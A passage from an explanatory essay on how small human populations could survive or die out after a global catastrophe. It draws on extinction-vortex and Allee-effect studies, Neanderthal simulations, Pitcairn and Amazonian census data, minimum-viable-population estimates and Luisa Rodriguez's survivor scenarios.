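The fate of a population of millions therefore depends on how deadly and frequent the worst worldwide shocks are, and on how quickly people multiply between them. Simulations without such shocks suggest that moderately large populations face very little risk over a century. *A general relationship between population size and extinction risk* (Ball, Balmford and colleagues, 2024) reports about five billion simulations of some 1,700 model populations with different breeding systems, growth rates and amounts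 of environmental variation. For most of these populations, the risk of extinction within 100 years was negligible once the carrying capacity reached 10,000, and often well below that. But a century is less than four human generations, and the study left out any model population that could not survive a century even at a carrying capacity of 3 million.

### Animal populations that died out

Fagan and Holmes looked for wild vertebrate populations that biologists had counted every year until none were left. They found ten, with records of 12 to 21 years: five of birds, two of mammals, two of turtles and one of salmon. In four, numbers never rose again after falling below 50. Two others rose briefly from fewer than ten animals. On average, the final unbroken decline began at 70 animals, or 49 without the salmon, though three populations fell straight to extinction from more than 100.

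The declines became steeper towards the end. In the trend that Fagan and Holmes fitted to the nine land populations, numbers fell by about 15 per cent in a year when extinction was ten years away and by about 37 per cent when it was one year away. The final drop to zero exaggerates this trend, but a weaker one remained when they excluded that drop. Year-to-year changes also became more erratic. A given number of animals seemed to delay extinction for less time in the last nine years than it had earlier, though this difference may partly come from the method, because Fagan and Holmes sorted the counts by how many years each population had left.

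Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 35 populations of 32 species (25 birds, five mammals and two reptiles). Most came from a database of more than 25,000 vertebrate populations. Each record covered at least ten years, included at least five counts before extinction, and ended with more than one count of zero, to reduce the risk of declaring a population extinct when surveyors had merely missed the remaining animals. Declines again grew steeper and more erratic as extinction approached. Both effects were weaker in larger species, which tend to live longer and spread their breeding over many years, so one bad year harms them less. That is mildly encouraging for humans, who are large and breed slowly, but most of the species were birds, and the study included nothing like a human society.

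These patterns match what Gilpin and Soulé expected, but they do not establish the cause. Fagan and Holmes had no genetic data, so they could not check whether inbreeding contributed. Individual luck alone would make the size of a shrinking population more erratic, and hunting or disease may have caused some of the declines from the start.

Neither study shows how often small populations die out, because both include only populations that did. Even if 99 of every 100 populations of 30 animals recovered, a sample of extinctions would include only the one that died out. Fagan and Holmes acknowledge this and decline to estimate a general risk of extinction from their data. Human intervention skews the sample further. Wild California condors fell from more than 50 to 12 in 11 years, but managers then captured the remaining birds to breed them in safety, so a list of extinctions would leave out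 that decline. Williams and colleagues also say they cannot identify a population size below which extinction becomes inevitable.

### Simulated populations that could escape

A simulation can follow both the populations that recover and those that die out. In *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues (2023) simulated groups of 20 or 100 individuals after a sudden change in their environment. At first, the expected number of offspring per individual was only about 0.65, so a group would die out unless it evolved quickly enough to fit its new surroundings. Biologists call this kind of recovery evolutionary rescue. Some groups could grow without limit, while in others competition for resources reduced births as numbers rose, with a carrying capacity of about 165. They ran each combination of conditions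 1,000 times for up to 50 generations.

The vortex appeared in the groups that died out. Over their last three generations, their numbers and genetic variation both fell faster and faster. In the final generation they lost 17 per cent of their remaining variation, and by then they had stopped adapting. Competition made extinction more likely, especially for the groups that seemed safest. It multiplied the odds of extinction by five among groups that began with 100 individuals and plenty of genetic variation, but by two at most among groups that began with 20.

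Yet many groups escaped. With competition, 71 per cent of the groups that began with 100 individuals and high variation evolved enough to keep their average expected offspring above replacement for three generations in a row. The figure was 16 per cent for groups that began with 20 individuals and low variation, and more than a third of the small groups that reached this point later died out. People might have better odds in a changed climate because they can change their crops, clothing or home within a lifetime, whereas the simulated individuals could adapt only through their genes.

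### At what size could humans enter the vortex?

An isolated group of a few dozen people would be in danger within a few centuries, since inbreeding would build up and a single epidemic or an unlucky run of births could wipe it out. Genetic decline would be slower in a group of several hundred, but a local disaster could still cut it to a few dozen. Mutations could eventually do serious damage to a population with an effective size below about 4,000, though only over tens of thousands of years. Such a population could have considerably more than 4,000 people, because effective size is usually smaller than the headcount.

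A population of 8 million survivors is far larger than any of these. If they lived in isolated bands of 50, there would be 160,000 bands, and many might spiral to extinction separately. Mawass and colleagues cite research showing that the build-up of harmful mutations threatens a fragmented population more than a well-mixed one of the same total size. But neighbours could resettle an empty valley, and a few marriages between bands would slow the inbreeding in both. The vortex would threaten the whole species only if something else first killed nearly all the survivors. A second disaster that killed 999 in every 1,000 people would reduce the 8 million to 8,000, a population whose effective size might be below 4,000, and a third disaster as deadly would leave eight people.

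## Does population growth fail when people are too few?

An Allee effect could make a small, isolated group shrink even with plenty of land and food. The biologist Warder Clyde Allee, after whom the effect is named, found in the 1930s that goldfish survive better when there are more of them in the tank. The logistic equation instead assumes that growth per head is always fastest when the population is smallest.

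### Weak and strong effects

A weak Allee effect slows growth at low numbers but leaves it positive, while a strong one makes the smallest populations shrink, according to *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves*. The Allee threshold is the population size at which growth turns from negative to positive. Below it, a population can disappear even from an otherwise favourable environment (*The spread of non-native species*).

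People depend on each other in several ways that could produce such an effect. A band of 20 might include only three or four unmarried adults, and they might be siblings or all of one sex. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, also list a shortage of helpers for hunting, guarding the kill from other animals and looking after children. Sharing food is also more reliable in larger groups. If each hunter succeeds one day in five, two hunters come home with nothing on 64 per cent of days, but ten hunters on only 11 per cent. Larger groups can also divide their labour, so one person can become a skilled midwife or smith. In a group of 30, losing the only midwife might raise the death rate of newborns for years.

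*Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?*, a study of African wild dogs, suggests that the benefits of cooperation may shrink disproportionately as numbers fall. But this loss need not stop a population from growing. The wolf study distinguishes component Allee effects, which reduce something like births or survival, from demographic ones, which reduce overall growth. A small band may have trouble finding marriage partners, but it may also have more game and better land for each person, and these advantages may outweigh the difficulty.

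### Why the threshold cannot hold a population

A strong Allee effect adds a second bracket to the logistic equation:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)(N/T − 1)

K is still the carrying capacity and T is the Allee threshold. The constant g is now the rate at which a very small population shrinks. The population stays constant if it is at zero, T or K. Below T the new bracket is negative, so the population shrinks to zero. Between T and K both brackets are positive, so it grows towards K, and above K it shrinks back to K.

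Zero and K are therefore stable, but T is not. A population at T is like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* calls this bistability, meaning that the same population can end up in either of two states, depending on its starting size.

Suppose K is 5,000, T is 500 and g is 0.5 per cent a year. A group of 600 reaches 4,500 after about 465 years. A group of 400 falls to 50 after about 750 years and to one person after about 1,550. A group of exactly 500 would stay at 500 if chance played no part. But with the birth and death rates used earlier, chance in individual births and deaths typically changes a population of that size by about six people a year, so it would eventually either grow towards 5,000 or decline towards extinction.

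A strong Allee effect therefore cannot by itself keep humanity small for long. A population can settle at a low level only if something else, such as a colder climate or the loss of farming, reduces the carrying capacity K, and K remains above the threshold T. A weak Allee effect creates no threshold and only delays the return to K.

If K falls below T, the population declines from any starting size. The equation above fails in this case, because both brackets are negative between K and T, and their product makes an overcrowded population grow. A model that keeps births and deaths apart avoids the problem. Suppose that

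births per head each year = 0.04 · N/(N + A)

deaths per head each year = 0.03 + 0.01 · N/L

A is the population at which births fall to half their usual rate, and L is the number of people the land would support without an Allee effect. If A is 100 and L is 2,000, populations below a threshold of 400 die out, and larger ones settle at a stable population of 1,500. If the soil deteriorates and L falls to 1,500, the threshold rises to 500 and the stable population drops to 900. When L reaches about 1,390, the threshold and the stable population meet at about 650. On any poorer land, such as a valley with enough food for 1,300 people, every population dies out.

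A population can also crash below the threshold after growing too large, as animals do in one case in *Population control methods*. Survivors who lived on stored grain and tinned food could likewise grow too numerous for their fields to feed, and crash when the stores ran out.

### The Neanderthal simulations

Vaesen and colleagues tested whether such effects could have ended the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Estimates of their total population range from 5,000 to 70,000. To see whether small numbers alone could explain the extinction, the researchers assumed that Neanderthals had no disadvantage against modern humans. They took birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers, with one child per woman every three years, and death rates from a standard life table that closely matches such groups.

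They built two models. The first, a matrix model, follows only women and leaves out luck. The matrix gives, for each age, the average number of daughters a woman has in a year and her chance of surviving to the next. Multiplying the number of women at each age by this matrix gives the numbers a year later. Eventually the population grows by a constant factor each year, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which here was 1.008, or growth of 0.8 per cent a year.

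The second model ran in VORTEX, a program conservation biologists use to study endangered animals. It simulates each individual and randomly determines who breeds, who dies and whether each baby is male or female. Without inbreeding or Allee effects, the simulated populations grew by 0.76 per cent a year, close to the figure from the matrix model.

The main simulations started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people and ran for 10,000 years, ten times for each setting. Inbreeding alone, at the strengths estimated for modern humans, endangered only the populations that began with 50. For the Allee effect, Vaesen and colleagues let the share of women who give birth in a year, E, depend on the size of the population:

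E = p₀ · N/(N + A)

where p₀ is 0.33, the share when numbers are no constraint. For each starting size they searched for the lowest A at which at least one of the ten runs ended in extinction, and the lowest at which all ten did.

For 1,000 people, extinctions began at A = 200, and all ten runs ended in extinction at A = 301. When A is 301, N/(N + A) is 1,000/1,301, or 0.77, so E falls from 0.33 to 0.25 and the average interval between births lengthens from three years to four. Death rates stay the same, so the population shrinks and the interval lengthens further, to nearly five years when 500 people remain and twelve when 100 remain.

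Recent hunter-gatherer groups average 2.3 to 5.4 years between births, so four years is ordinary. At every starting population size, the interval needed for extinction fell within this range. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that Allee effects were probably "a key, and perhaps even a sufficient, factor" in the Neanderthals' extinction. Adding the strongest inbreeding estimated for modern humans made the smallest populations more vulnerable but did not affect those that began with 500.

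They consider their result cautious, because in their models low numbers reduce only births, whereas a shortage of helpers might also kill children. They also left out consecutive bad years. But ten runs give only a rough idea of risk. If the true chance of extinction were 10 per cent, all ten populations would survive about 35 per cent of the time.

Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) found in *Living on the edge* that a much smaller fall in births would be enough. They simulated 35,000 Neanderthal women, and by implication as many men, in three linked regions of Europe. They ran each scenario 10,000 times, with birth, death and migration rates varying at random from year to year. They then lowered the birth rate of women aged 18 to 20, about a tenth of all females.

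| Fall in young women's birth rate | Runs that ended in extinction | Average time to extinction in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,242 |
| 5% | 75% | 7,134 |
| 8% | 93% | 4,811 |

These falls were enough because Degioanni and colleagues chose baseline rates at which the population neither grew nor shrank on average. They also counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, which they treated as a point of no return. A population of 70,000 will fall to 5,000 in 10,000 years if it shrinks by only 0.026 per cent a year, or one person in about 3,800. Even with no fall in births, the population dropped below 5,000 in 26 per cent of the runs.

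The model by Degioanni and colleagues also has no Allee effect, since its birth and death rates do not depend on the number of people. They suggest that food shortages might have lowered the young women's fertility. Their result shows how easily a population with no natural growth can die out, but it gives no reason to think that the population's small size caused the fall in births.

### How far the results apply to survivors

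Much of Vaesen and colleagues' result also depends on the growth assumed at the start. In their matrix model, a population of 70,000 holds steady when the interval between births is 3.84 years. If the interval is any longer, births fall more than 22 per cent below the baseline and the population shrinks. For a scarcity of people to produce that interval at 70,000, A would have to be about 19,600. Scarcity would then halve births in a population of 19,600, which is hard to believe. A modest lengthening of intervals therefore leads to extinction mostly because the model population grew so slowly to begin with, and the same lengthening would be as deadly if poor food or disease caused it.

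The range of birth intervals among recent hunter-gatherers doesn't show that the effect occurred either. Some of them have children four or five years apart, but Vaesen and colleagues offer no evidence that small numbers are the reason. At the model's death rates, a population that had children five years apart would die out however large it was. Groups that persist with such intervals must have lower death rates than the model assumes, or gain people from elsewhere.

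A short formula shows how much the baseline matters. Let R be the factor by which a population multiplies in each generation when numbers are no constraint. If scarcity reduces births by the factor N/(N + A), growth stops when R · N/(N + A) = 1, which gives a threshold of

N = A/(R − 1)

*Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, a study of ragweed, uses the same term for the share of plants that find a mate. The break-even interval of 3.84 years implies that R is 1.28 for the simulated Neanderthals, so with A = 301 their threshold is about 1,075 people. A population that could otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year would have an R of about 2.24 and, with the same A, a threshold of only about 240 people.

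Whether survivors would face a dangerous threshold depends on A and on how fast they could otherwise multiply. Nobody has measured A in humans. Vaesen and colleagues asked how strong an Allee effect would have to be to cause extinction, not how strong it is. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) report in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* that ecologists have measured few Allee effects in nature, even in other species. Animals adapt to low numbers, and it is hard to show that a particular mechanism caused a population to change.

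### Small groups that grew quickly

Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific provides some of the missing evidence about people. Mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there with Polynesian companions in 1790. In 1791 the island had 13 men, 11 women and 3 children (Whalesite, *Pitcairn Island*). The settlers' first decade was so violent that only one of the founding men, John Adams, survived it (Albert, 2021, *Mary Ann Christian, Exercising Social and Spatial Agency*). By 1808 there were 32 islanders, including only two adult men and seven adult women (Whalesite).

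Those 32 people had become 66 by 1825, 106 by 1839 and 193 by 1856, according to the Pitcairn Islands Study Center's *Census Data*. The population grew by about 3.7 per cent a year from 1808, fast enough to double every 19 years. Immigration contributed little directly, since all but three of the 187 islanders in the mid-1850s had been born there, according to Whalesite. *Pitcairn Island* (Paxton 1988) explains that the islanders asked to move to Norfolk Island in 1856 because there were too many of them for the island's resources.

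Brewis reports in *Fertility and Analogy in Pacific Palaeodemography* that women on Pitcairn had an average of 11.45 children. Her other averages for Pacific island populations range from about one, where gonorrhoea had made many women infertile, to almost nine. If A had been 301 on Pitcairn, women in a group of 32 would have had a child about once in 31 years. Even an A of 10 would have cut their births by a quarter, and women who averaged more than 11 children can hardly have lost that many births because there were too few people.

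But Pitcairn may be a poor guide to other small groups. Brewis describes a dispute over whether archaeologists should use it to model early Polynesian settlements, since its fertility, age structure and technology were unusual. The settlers also lived close together on one small island, so possible partners were near each other despite the small population. And settlements that failed might have left no census, so the recorded cases may overrepresent successes.

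Indigenous societies in Brazil give a larger sample. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied censuses of 238 societies that had survived epidemics and violence after contact with outsiders. Among 128 groups with suitable records, the median low point was 108 people, and several groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. About 85 per cent of the surviving populations grew after contact, most by about 3 to 4 per cent a year. Neither distance from roads and towns nor the year of contact, a rough guide to the medicine of the time, had a significant effect on their growth.

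These figures make a threshold of 1,000 people look implausible for such groups, though a much lower one is still possible. Hamilton and colleagues studied only survivors, and colonization had wiped out about 75 per cent of the known societies in Brazil. Disease and violence may explain those losses without any Allee effect. Some of the growth also came from immigration and from groups merging, which is one way to escape the problems of small numbers.

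The uncontacted groups that remain in Amazonia fit an Allee effect better. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) reports from satellite images that one population of 500 to 1,000 people was clearing 17 per cent more land each year and that its villages had spread in three directions. The population probably grew more slowly than its fields, since steel tools may have made clearing easier. Smaller isolated groups showed little sign of growth. But miners, drug traffickers and disease also threaten these groups, and a single attack does proportionately more harm to 50 people than to 1,000. With only one clearly growing population to compare, nobody can tell whether the smaller groups' apparent lack of growth is due to an Allee effect or to these dangers.

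A small population can also shrink for reasons unrelated to its size. On the Scottish islands of St Kilda, the population fell from more than 100 to 36 in the century before the last residents left in 1930. Emigration played a part, but *Population changes in St Kilda during the 19th and 20th centuries* found that deaths also outnumbered births. Early in the period, this was mainly because tetanus killed many newborns. A larger community with the same infection would have lost the same share of its children.

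After a global collapse, the number of people survivors could reach would matter more than the world total. If 8 million people were spread evenly over the Earth's 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land, a circle with a radius of 25 kilometres, roughly a day's walk, would contain about 120 people. That is close to the median low point from which the Brazilian groups recovered. Survivors would probably gather where there was food and shelter, so many would have far more neighbours, though a few families in a remote region might have none.

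The same problem could slow the resettlement of empty regions. *The spread of non-native species* explains that when a few animals or plants of an invading species travel far from the rest, an Allee effect can stop them from establishing a new population. Ten people who crossed a mountain range to farm an empty valley might fail for this reason, even if the valley could feed thousands and the community they left was growing.

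## How many survivors would be enough?

Even above a growth threshold, if humans have one, a small group that grows in most years can be wiped out by inbreeding, an epidemic or a run of bad harvests. Conservation biologists consider these dangers together when they estimate the minimum viable population, the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time.

### Setting the standard

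A minimum viable population means little without a stated chance of survival and period. The biologist Mark Shaffer, who introduced the concept in 1981, set the standard at a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, point out that he chose this standard "tentatively and arbitrarily", and that a 95 per cent chance over 50 to 100 years later became more common. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a population with a 95 per cent chance of lasting 100 years would have a 40 per cent chance of dying out within 1,000.

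Biologists usually find the minimum by simulation, with programs such as VORTEX, which Vaesen and colleagues used for the Neanderthals. The modeller decides whether to include catastrophes and inbreeding, then runs the program many times from the same starting size. The share of runs in which the population dies out estimates the risk of extinction, and the modeller adjusts the starting size until it just meets the standard. Suppose the population dies out in 80 of 1,000 runs when it starts at 300, and in 8 of 1,000 when it starts at 900. Both sizes meet a 90 per cent standard for survival, but only 900 meets a 99 per cent standard.

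### The 50/500 rule

The 50/500 rule, an older shortcut from 1980, requires no simulation. Under this rule, an effective population size of 50 is enough to avoid harmful inbreeding, and 500 is enough to preserve a species' ability to evolve when its surroundings change. The biologists Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook proposed doubling both figures, to 100 and 1,000. In ConservationBytes' *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014), Bradshaw explains that 50 is too few to prevent inbreeding damage in most species studied.

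A population with an effective size of 50 loses about 33 per cent of its genetic variation in 40 generations, according to the formula given earlier. The loss is 18 per cent for an effective size of 100, 3.9 per cent for 500, and 2 per cent for 1,000.

These are effective sizes, and headcounts must be larger. Bradshaw puts the average ratio of effective size to headcount at 0.1 to 0.2, so an effective size of 50 requires 250 to 500 individuals, and one of 1,000 requires 5,000 to 10,000. That ratio is an average across species, and a human group in which most adults married and had similar numbers of children would have a higher ratio and need fewer people.

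Neither version of the rule estimates a group's chance of survival. A group with an effective size of 1,000 could still starve in its first winter. Flather and colleagues describe 50 and 500 as goals for genetic diversity, with little direct connection to extinction.

### The figure of 4,169

Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, gathered three decades of published estimates, keeping 141 sources that covered 212 species. The estimates used different standards, so Traill and colleagues converted each one to the population needed for a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, with inbreeding and catastrophes included. The median was 4,169 individuals (95 per cent confidence interval 3,577 to 5,129). For the 95 mammal species, it was 3,876.

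The conversion works on logarithms:

ln(new minimum) = ln(old minimum) + 22.56 · ln(0.99/P) + 0.4365 · ln(40/G) + 1.23 + 0.43

P is the chance of survival in the original estimate and G is its horizon in generations. The last two terms account for inbreeding and catastrophes, and each drops out if the original estimate already included that danger. For example, an estimate of 500 animals for a 95 per cent chance of survival over ten generations, with neither danger included, becomes about 12,200. Requiring a higher chance of survival multiplies the estimate by 2.5, the longer horizon by 1.8, inbreeding by 3.4 and catastrophes by 1.5.

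For people, 40 generations is about 1,080 years. The figure of 4,169 is a median, so half the species in the sample need more. No one can work out a human figure from people's large size and slow breeding, because body weight, generation length and the other traits that Traill and colleagues tested predicted very little of the variation in the minimum between species. They concluded that a population's minimum depends on its circumstances and that "there are no simple short-cuts to its derivation".

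### The dispute over a general threshold

Traill's team later proposed a rough general threshold, arguing that conservationists lack the time and money to work one out for every threatened species. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports their advice that 500 individuals could guard against inbreeding, but that long-term survival takes about 5,000, or slightly more or fewer for some species.

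Flather and colleagues replied that neither data nor theory supports a general threshold. A population's risk of extinction depends on what threatens it, how fast it can grow and how much its environment varies. Its size hardly matters if it is shrinking fast. The passenger pigeon, for example, died out after numbering 3 to 5 billion.

Their best evidence comes from Traill's own data, which included more than one estimate for 52 species. Even after conversion to the same standard, nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259, and those for the mountain gorilla from 630 to 11,919. The highest estimate for a species was typically about 15 times the lowest. When estimates for a single species vary this much, not finding a difference between mammals and insects is poor evidence that they need the same number.

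The median also depends on which populations are included. An analysis of 1,198 populations by Brook, Traill and Bradshaw gave a median of 1,181, but nearly half of them were shrinking. When Flather and colleagues kept only the roughly stable populations, the median fell to 355, and then to 280 when they also dropped estimates above about half a billion (the method had implied that the rook, a common bird in the crow family, needs a population of more than a billion).

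Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) replied in *Minimum viable population size* that they agreed there is no magic number and had never claimed one, but thought it imprudent to ignore minimum viable populations just because the estimates are imperfect. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Flather and colleagues also suspect that long-term survival takes thousands of individuals, spread over several populations. Nobody has any data on the survivors of a global collapse. A few thousand seems a fair first guess for them, but judging by the grizzly estimates, it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

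### Estimates for people

Estimates for humans disagree just as badly. Some come from plans for spacecraft that would take many generations to reach another star. Euronews (2018) reports that the researcher Frédéric Marin arrived at a crew of 98 and thinks the same number could also rebuild the species after a catastrophe. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier arrived at 14,000, and objects that a purely genetic minimum ignores real-world concerns. According to Live Science, Marin's figure is for a journey of 6,300 years. A crew whose effective size stayed at 98 for that long, about 234 generations, would keep only about 30 per cent of its original genetic variation. A crew would also set out with food, shelter and medicine that the survivors of a collapse might lack.

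Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 survivors with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A commenter traces the range to the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed that 100 people living fairly close together would be enough because groups of about 70 seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the New World. Such estimates usually rely on the genes of living descendants, so they measure effective population size, and the actual groups may have been several times larger. They also miss founding groups that failed, because those left no descendants to study.

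Rodriguez also mentions the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, descended from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have high rates of several inherited diseases, yet their numbers grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year. This is good evidence that a population can grow despite a severe genetic bottleneck. It is weaker evidence of how an isolated group would fare, since the founders lived among much larger societies with working farms and markets.

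The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Number | Horizon | Dangers considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's space crew | 98 | 6,300 years | Chiefly loss of genetic diversity |
| Rodriguez's range | 100 to 1,000 | None stated | Loss of genetic diversity |
| Neanderthal simulations without an Allee effect | More than 50 | 10,000 years | Luck in births and deaths, inbreeding |
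| Median of Traill and colleagues | 4,169 | 40 generations | Luck, bad years, inbreeding, catastrophes |

The low numbers come from calculations that leave out droughts, epidemics and other disasters. The Brazilian censuses showed that groups of 100 people have recovered many times, but a group that can recover is much less secure than one with a 99 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

### From 8 billion to 4,169

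To leave only 4,169 people alive, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one in 1.9 million of the world's 8 billion people. Even the highest estimate for grizzly bears, 44,259, is equivalent to one person in 180,000. A disaster with 8 million survivors would leave enough people for about 1,900 populations of 4,169.

So by headcount alone, almost any catastrophe that leaves survivors scattered across the world leaves enough of them. But a minimum viable population has to be a single group whose members can find partners and help each other through a bad year. A commenter on Rodriguez's essay points out that the 800 people (0.00001 per cent of today's population) claimed to be enough to repopulate the Earth would have to end up in the same place.

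If 4,169 survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the Earth's ice-free land, each band would have an area the size of Poland, and its nearest neighbours would be about 560 kilometres away. Most bands would probably die out without meeting anyone. The same number of people in one river valley might last for centuries, though a single epidemic could reach them all.

With more survivors, the distances between groups shrink quickly. Rodriguez found that if 800,000 people survived in groups of ten, a group would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to reach another. For groups of 100, the area would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. These figures assume that people are evenly spread and looking for each other, with no seas or mountains in between. But survivors would tend to meet at rivers, along roads and in the ruins of cities, and they could signal with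 fires on high ground or with salvaged radios. Rodriguez thinks it extremely likely that at least one group would end up above the minimum size.

The bands might prefer not to meet, especially if an epidemic had caused the collapse. Rodriguez expects some avoidance for months or years, but doubts that thousands of groups would all keep it up for a generation, because larger communities can divide their labour and so live better. Only a few groups need to join up for this argument to work.

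### Many groups, many chances

Scattering also helps, because independent groups are unlikely to all die out, as with the ten regions described earlier. Rodriguez applies this reasoning to 8 million survivors. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. At the same odds for each group, the chance of extinction is 45 per cent with 80 groups of 100,000 and 92 per cent with eight groups of a million. Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would die out so often.

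The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide disaster, such as several years without harvests, that raises each group's chance of dying out from 99 to 99.99 per cent. Each group's overall chance of dying out rises only from 99 to 99.1 per cent, but the chance that all 800 groups die out rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from the worldwide disaster. Rodriguez defends the assumption mainly by arguing that travel would be rare after a collapse and that it is hard to think of a drought or storm that covers a whole continent, let alone several. Nuclear winter is an exception, since it would cool the whole planet to some extent.

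### Rodriguez's three scenarios

Rodriguez estimated whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation, leaving aside later catastrophes and long stagnation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
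| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

These phrases stand for ranges of probability, and a commenter gives the range for the second scenario as 1 to 10 per cent.

Much of the case for survival rests on what Rodriguez calls the grace period, when people could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm and fish. This period would be longer if there were fewer survivors. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would last 50 years if they did not spoil. Rodriguez expects them to last well over a decade in practice, which is longer than a nuclear winter would last. Between 1 and 2 billion subsistence farmers already know how to grow food without much industry. But survival also depends heavily on local knowledge. The more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died slowly in the Arctic, where the Inuit had long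 known how to hunt.

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. That range is above 4,169, the median number that the species in Traill's sample need for a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations. The figures are compatible because Traill and colleagues had in mind populations that have fallen to a low level and then stabilised. People who had just lost their food supply and were scattered over several continents would still have to stabilise.

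A rough calculation shows how the turning point could arise. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, describe 80,000 survivors as living in groups of about 5,000, which makes 16 groups, and add that one surviving group of around 300 could rebuild the species. If each group of 5,000 had a 90 per cent chance of dying out, all 16 would do so 19 per cent of the time. The odds of extinction reach 50 per cent at six or seven groups, or about 33,000 people. (Rodriguez gives 90 per cent as the highest plausible figure for a group of 10,000 in the third scenario.)

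### Objections to the estimates

Several commenters find Rodriguez too pessimistic. One notes that if half of humanity died and nothing else broke, the rest would have twice as much farmland, fuel and stored food per person, and could keep the better half of the power stations running. Another compares the 800 million survivors of the second scenario with the world's population in 1750, when crop yields were far lower, and thinks even a 1 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction is too high.

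Others object in the opposite direction. Rodriguez expects fighting over supplies to reduce the 4 billion survivors of the first scenario to between 10 and 100 million, yet the group calculation for that scenario starts from 4 billion. The commenter who noticed this adds that such losses give each person about a 98.75 per cent chance of dying, which seems inconsistent with the view that a 99 per cent chance of losing a whole group is implausible. A person's chance of dying is different from a group's chance of being lost, since a group survives if only some of its members do. But a typical group of 1,000 would be reduced to about a dozen people, which is hardly a viable population. It would be safer to start from 10 million. The third scenario, which starts from only 800,000, suggests that the conclusion would still hold.

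Rodriguez's argument is weaker on war. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to use weapons of mass destruction. A commenter replies that some groups might regain the use of such weapons before anyone restored treaties or law and order, and that people also fight for power and revenge. If so, the danger would be greatest some years or decades after the collapse, when survivors had begun to recover.

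Rodriguez says the work is provisional and reports spending about an hour on whether the survivors would be too scattered and another on natural disasters. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* nevertheless uses Rodriguez's guesses to calculate the risk of extinction this century. The broad conclusion that 800,000 scattered people would probably not all die within a generation seems sound, because so many groups would have to fail at once. The number of survivors at which extinction becomes likely is much less certain, because it depends on how many groups form and how often the same misfortune strikes several of them.

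### After forty generations

A population can be viable by the usual standard and still have poor long-term prospects. A 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,080 years corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1 in 107,000 a year. If that risk never changed, the population would have a 91 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, a 39 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 and about a 1 in 11,000 chance of lasting a million. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, which is at least eight times lower.

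The risk would probably fall over time, because the population would grow if it had room. At 1 per cent a year, 4,169 people would become a million in about 550 years, and after that their original number would hardly matter. The minimum is therefore most useful for judging the first few centuries. If poor land or a harsh climate held the population at a few thousand, the risk would be the same each century.

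The simulations also contain little information about very rare disasters. Flather and colleagues examined the field data behind an earlier set of minimum estimates for 102 vertebrate species, and found that half the studies had lasted less than two generations, which for humans would be about 50 years. A drought that comes once in 20,000 years would strike about five times in 100,000 years, but 50 years of records would almost certainly miss it.

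## Have small or technologically static human populations lasted?

Fossils and ancient DNA cover far longer periods than any field study. They show that some human populations stayed small, technologically simple or both for many thousands of years.

### Life before farming

The oldest known fossils of anatomically modern humans are about 195,000 years old, or about 315,000 if one includes a find from Morocco with a more primitive braincase. Farming began less than 12,000 years ago, so our species has spent about 95 per cent of its existence without it. Earlier human species never farmed. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000.

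Technology did change during this time, but slowly and unevenly. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but these became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

These foragers weren't stagnating in the strict sense, because they had never had more advanced technology to lose. Their history shows that people can live with simple tools for a very long time, but it doesn't show how long people would take to rebuild after a collapse with the help of books, ruins and improved seeds.

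A single isolated group can also last for millennia. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* compares the DNA of north-west African foragers from about 15,000 years ago with that of people living there about 7,000 years ago. For at least 7,000 years, almost no new ancestry arrived from across the Mediterranean. The group survived despite very low genetic diversity, which was probably a result of its long isolation. Migrants then brought farming to the region, but if everyone in the world had lost farming, there would be no outsiders to reintroduce it.

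### The Neanderthals

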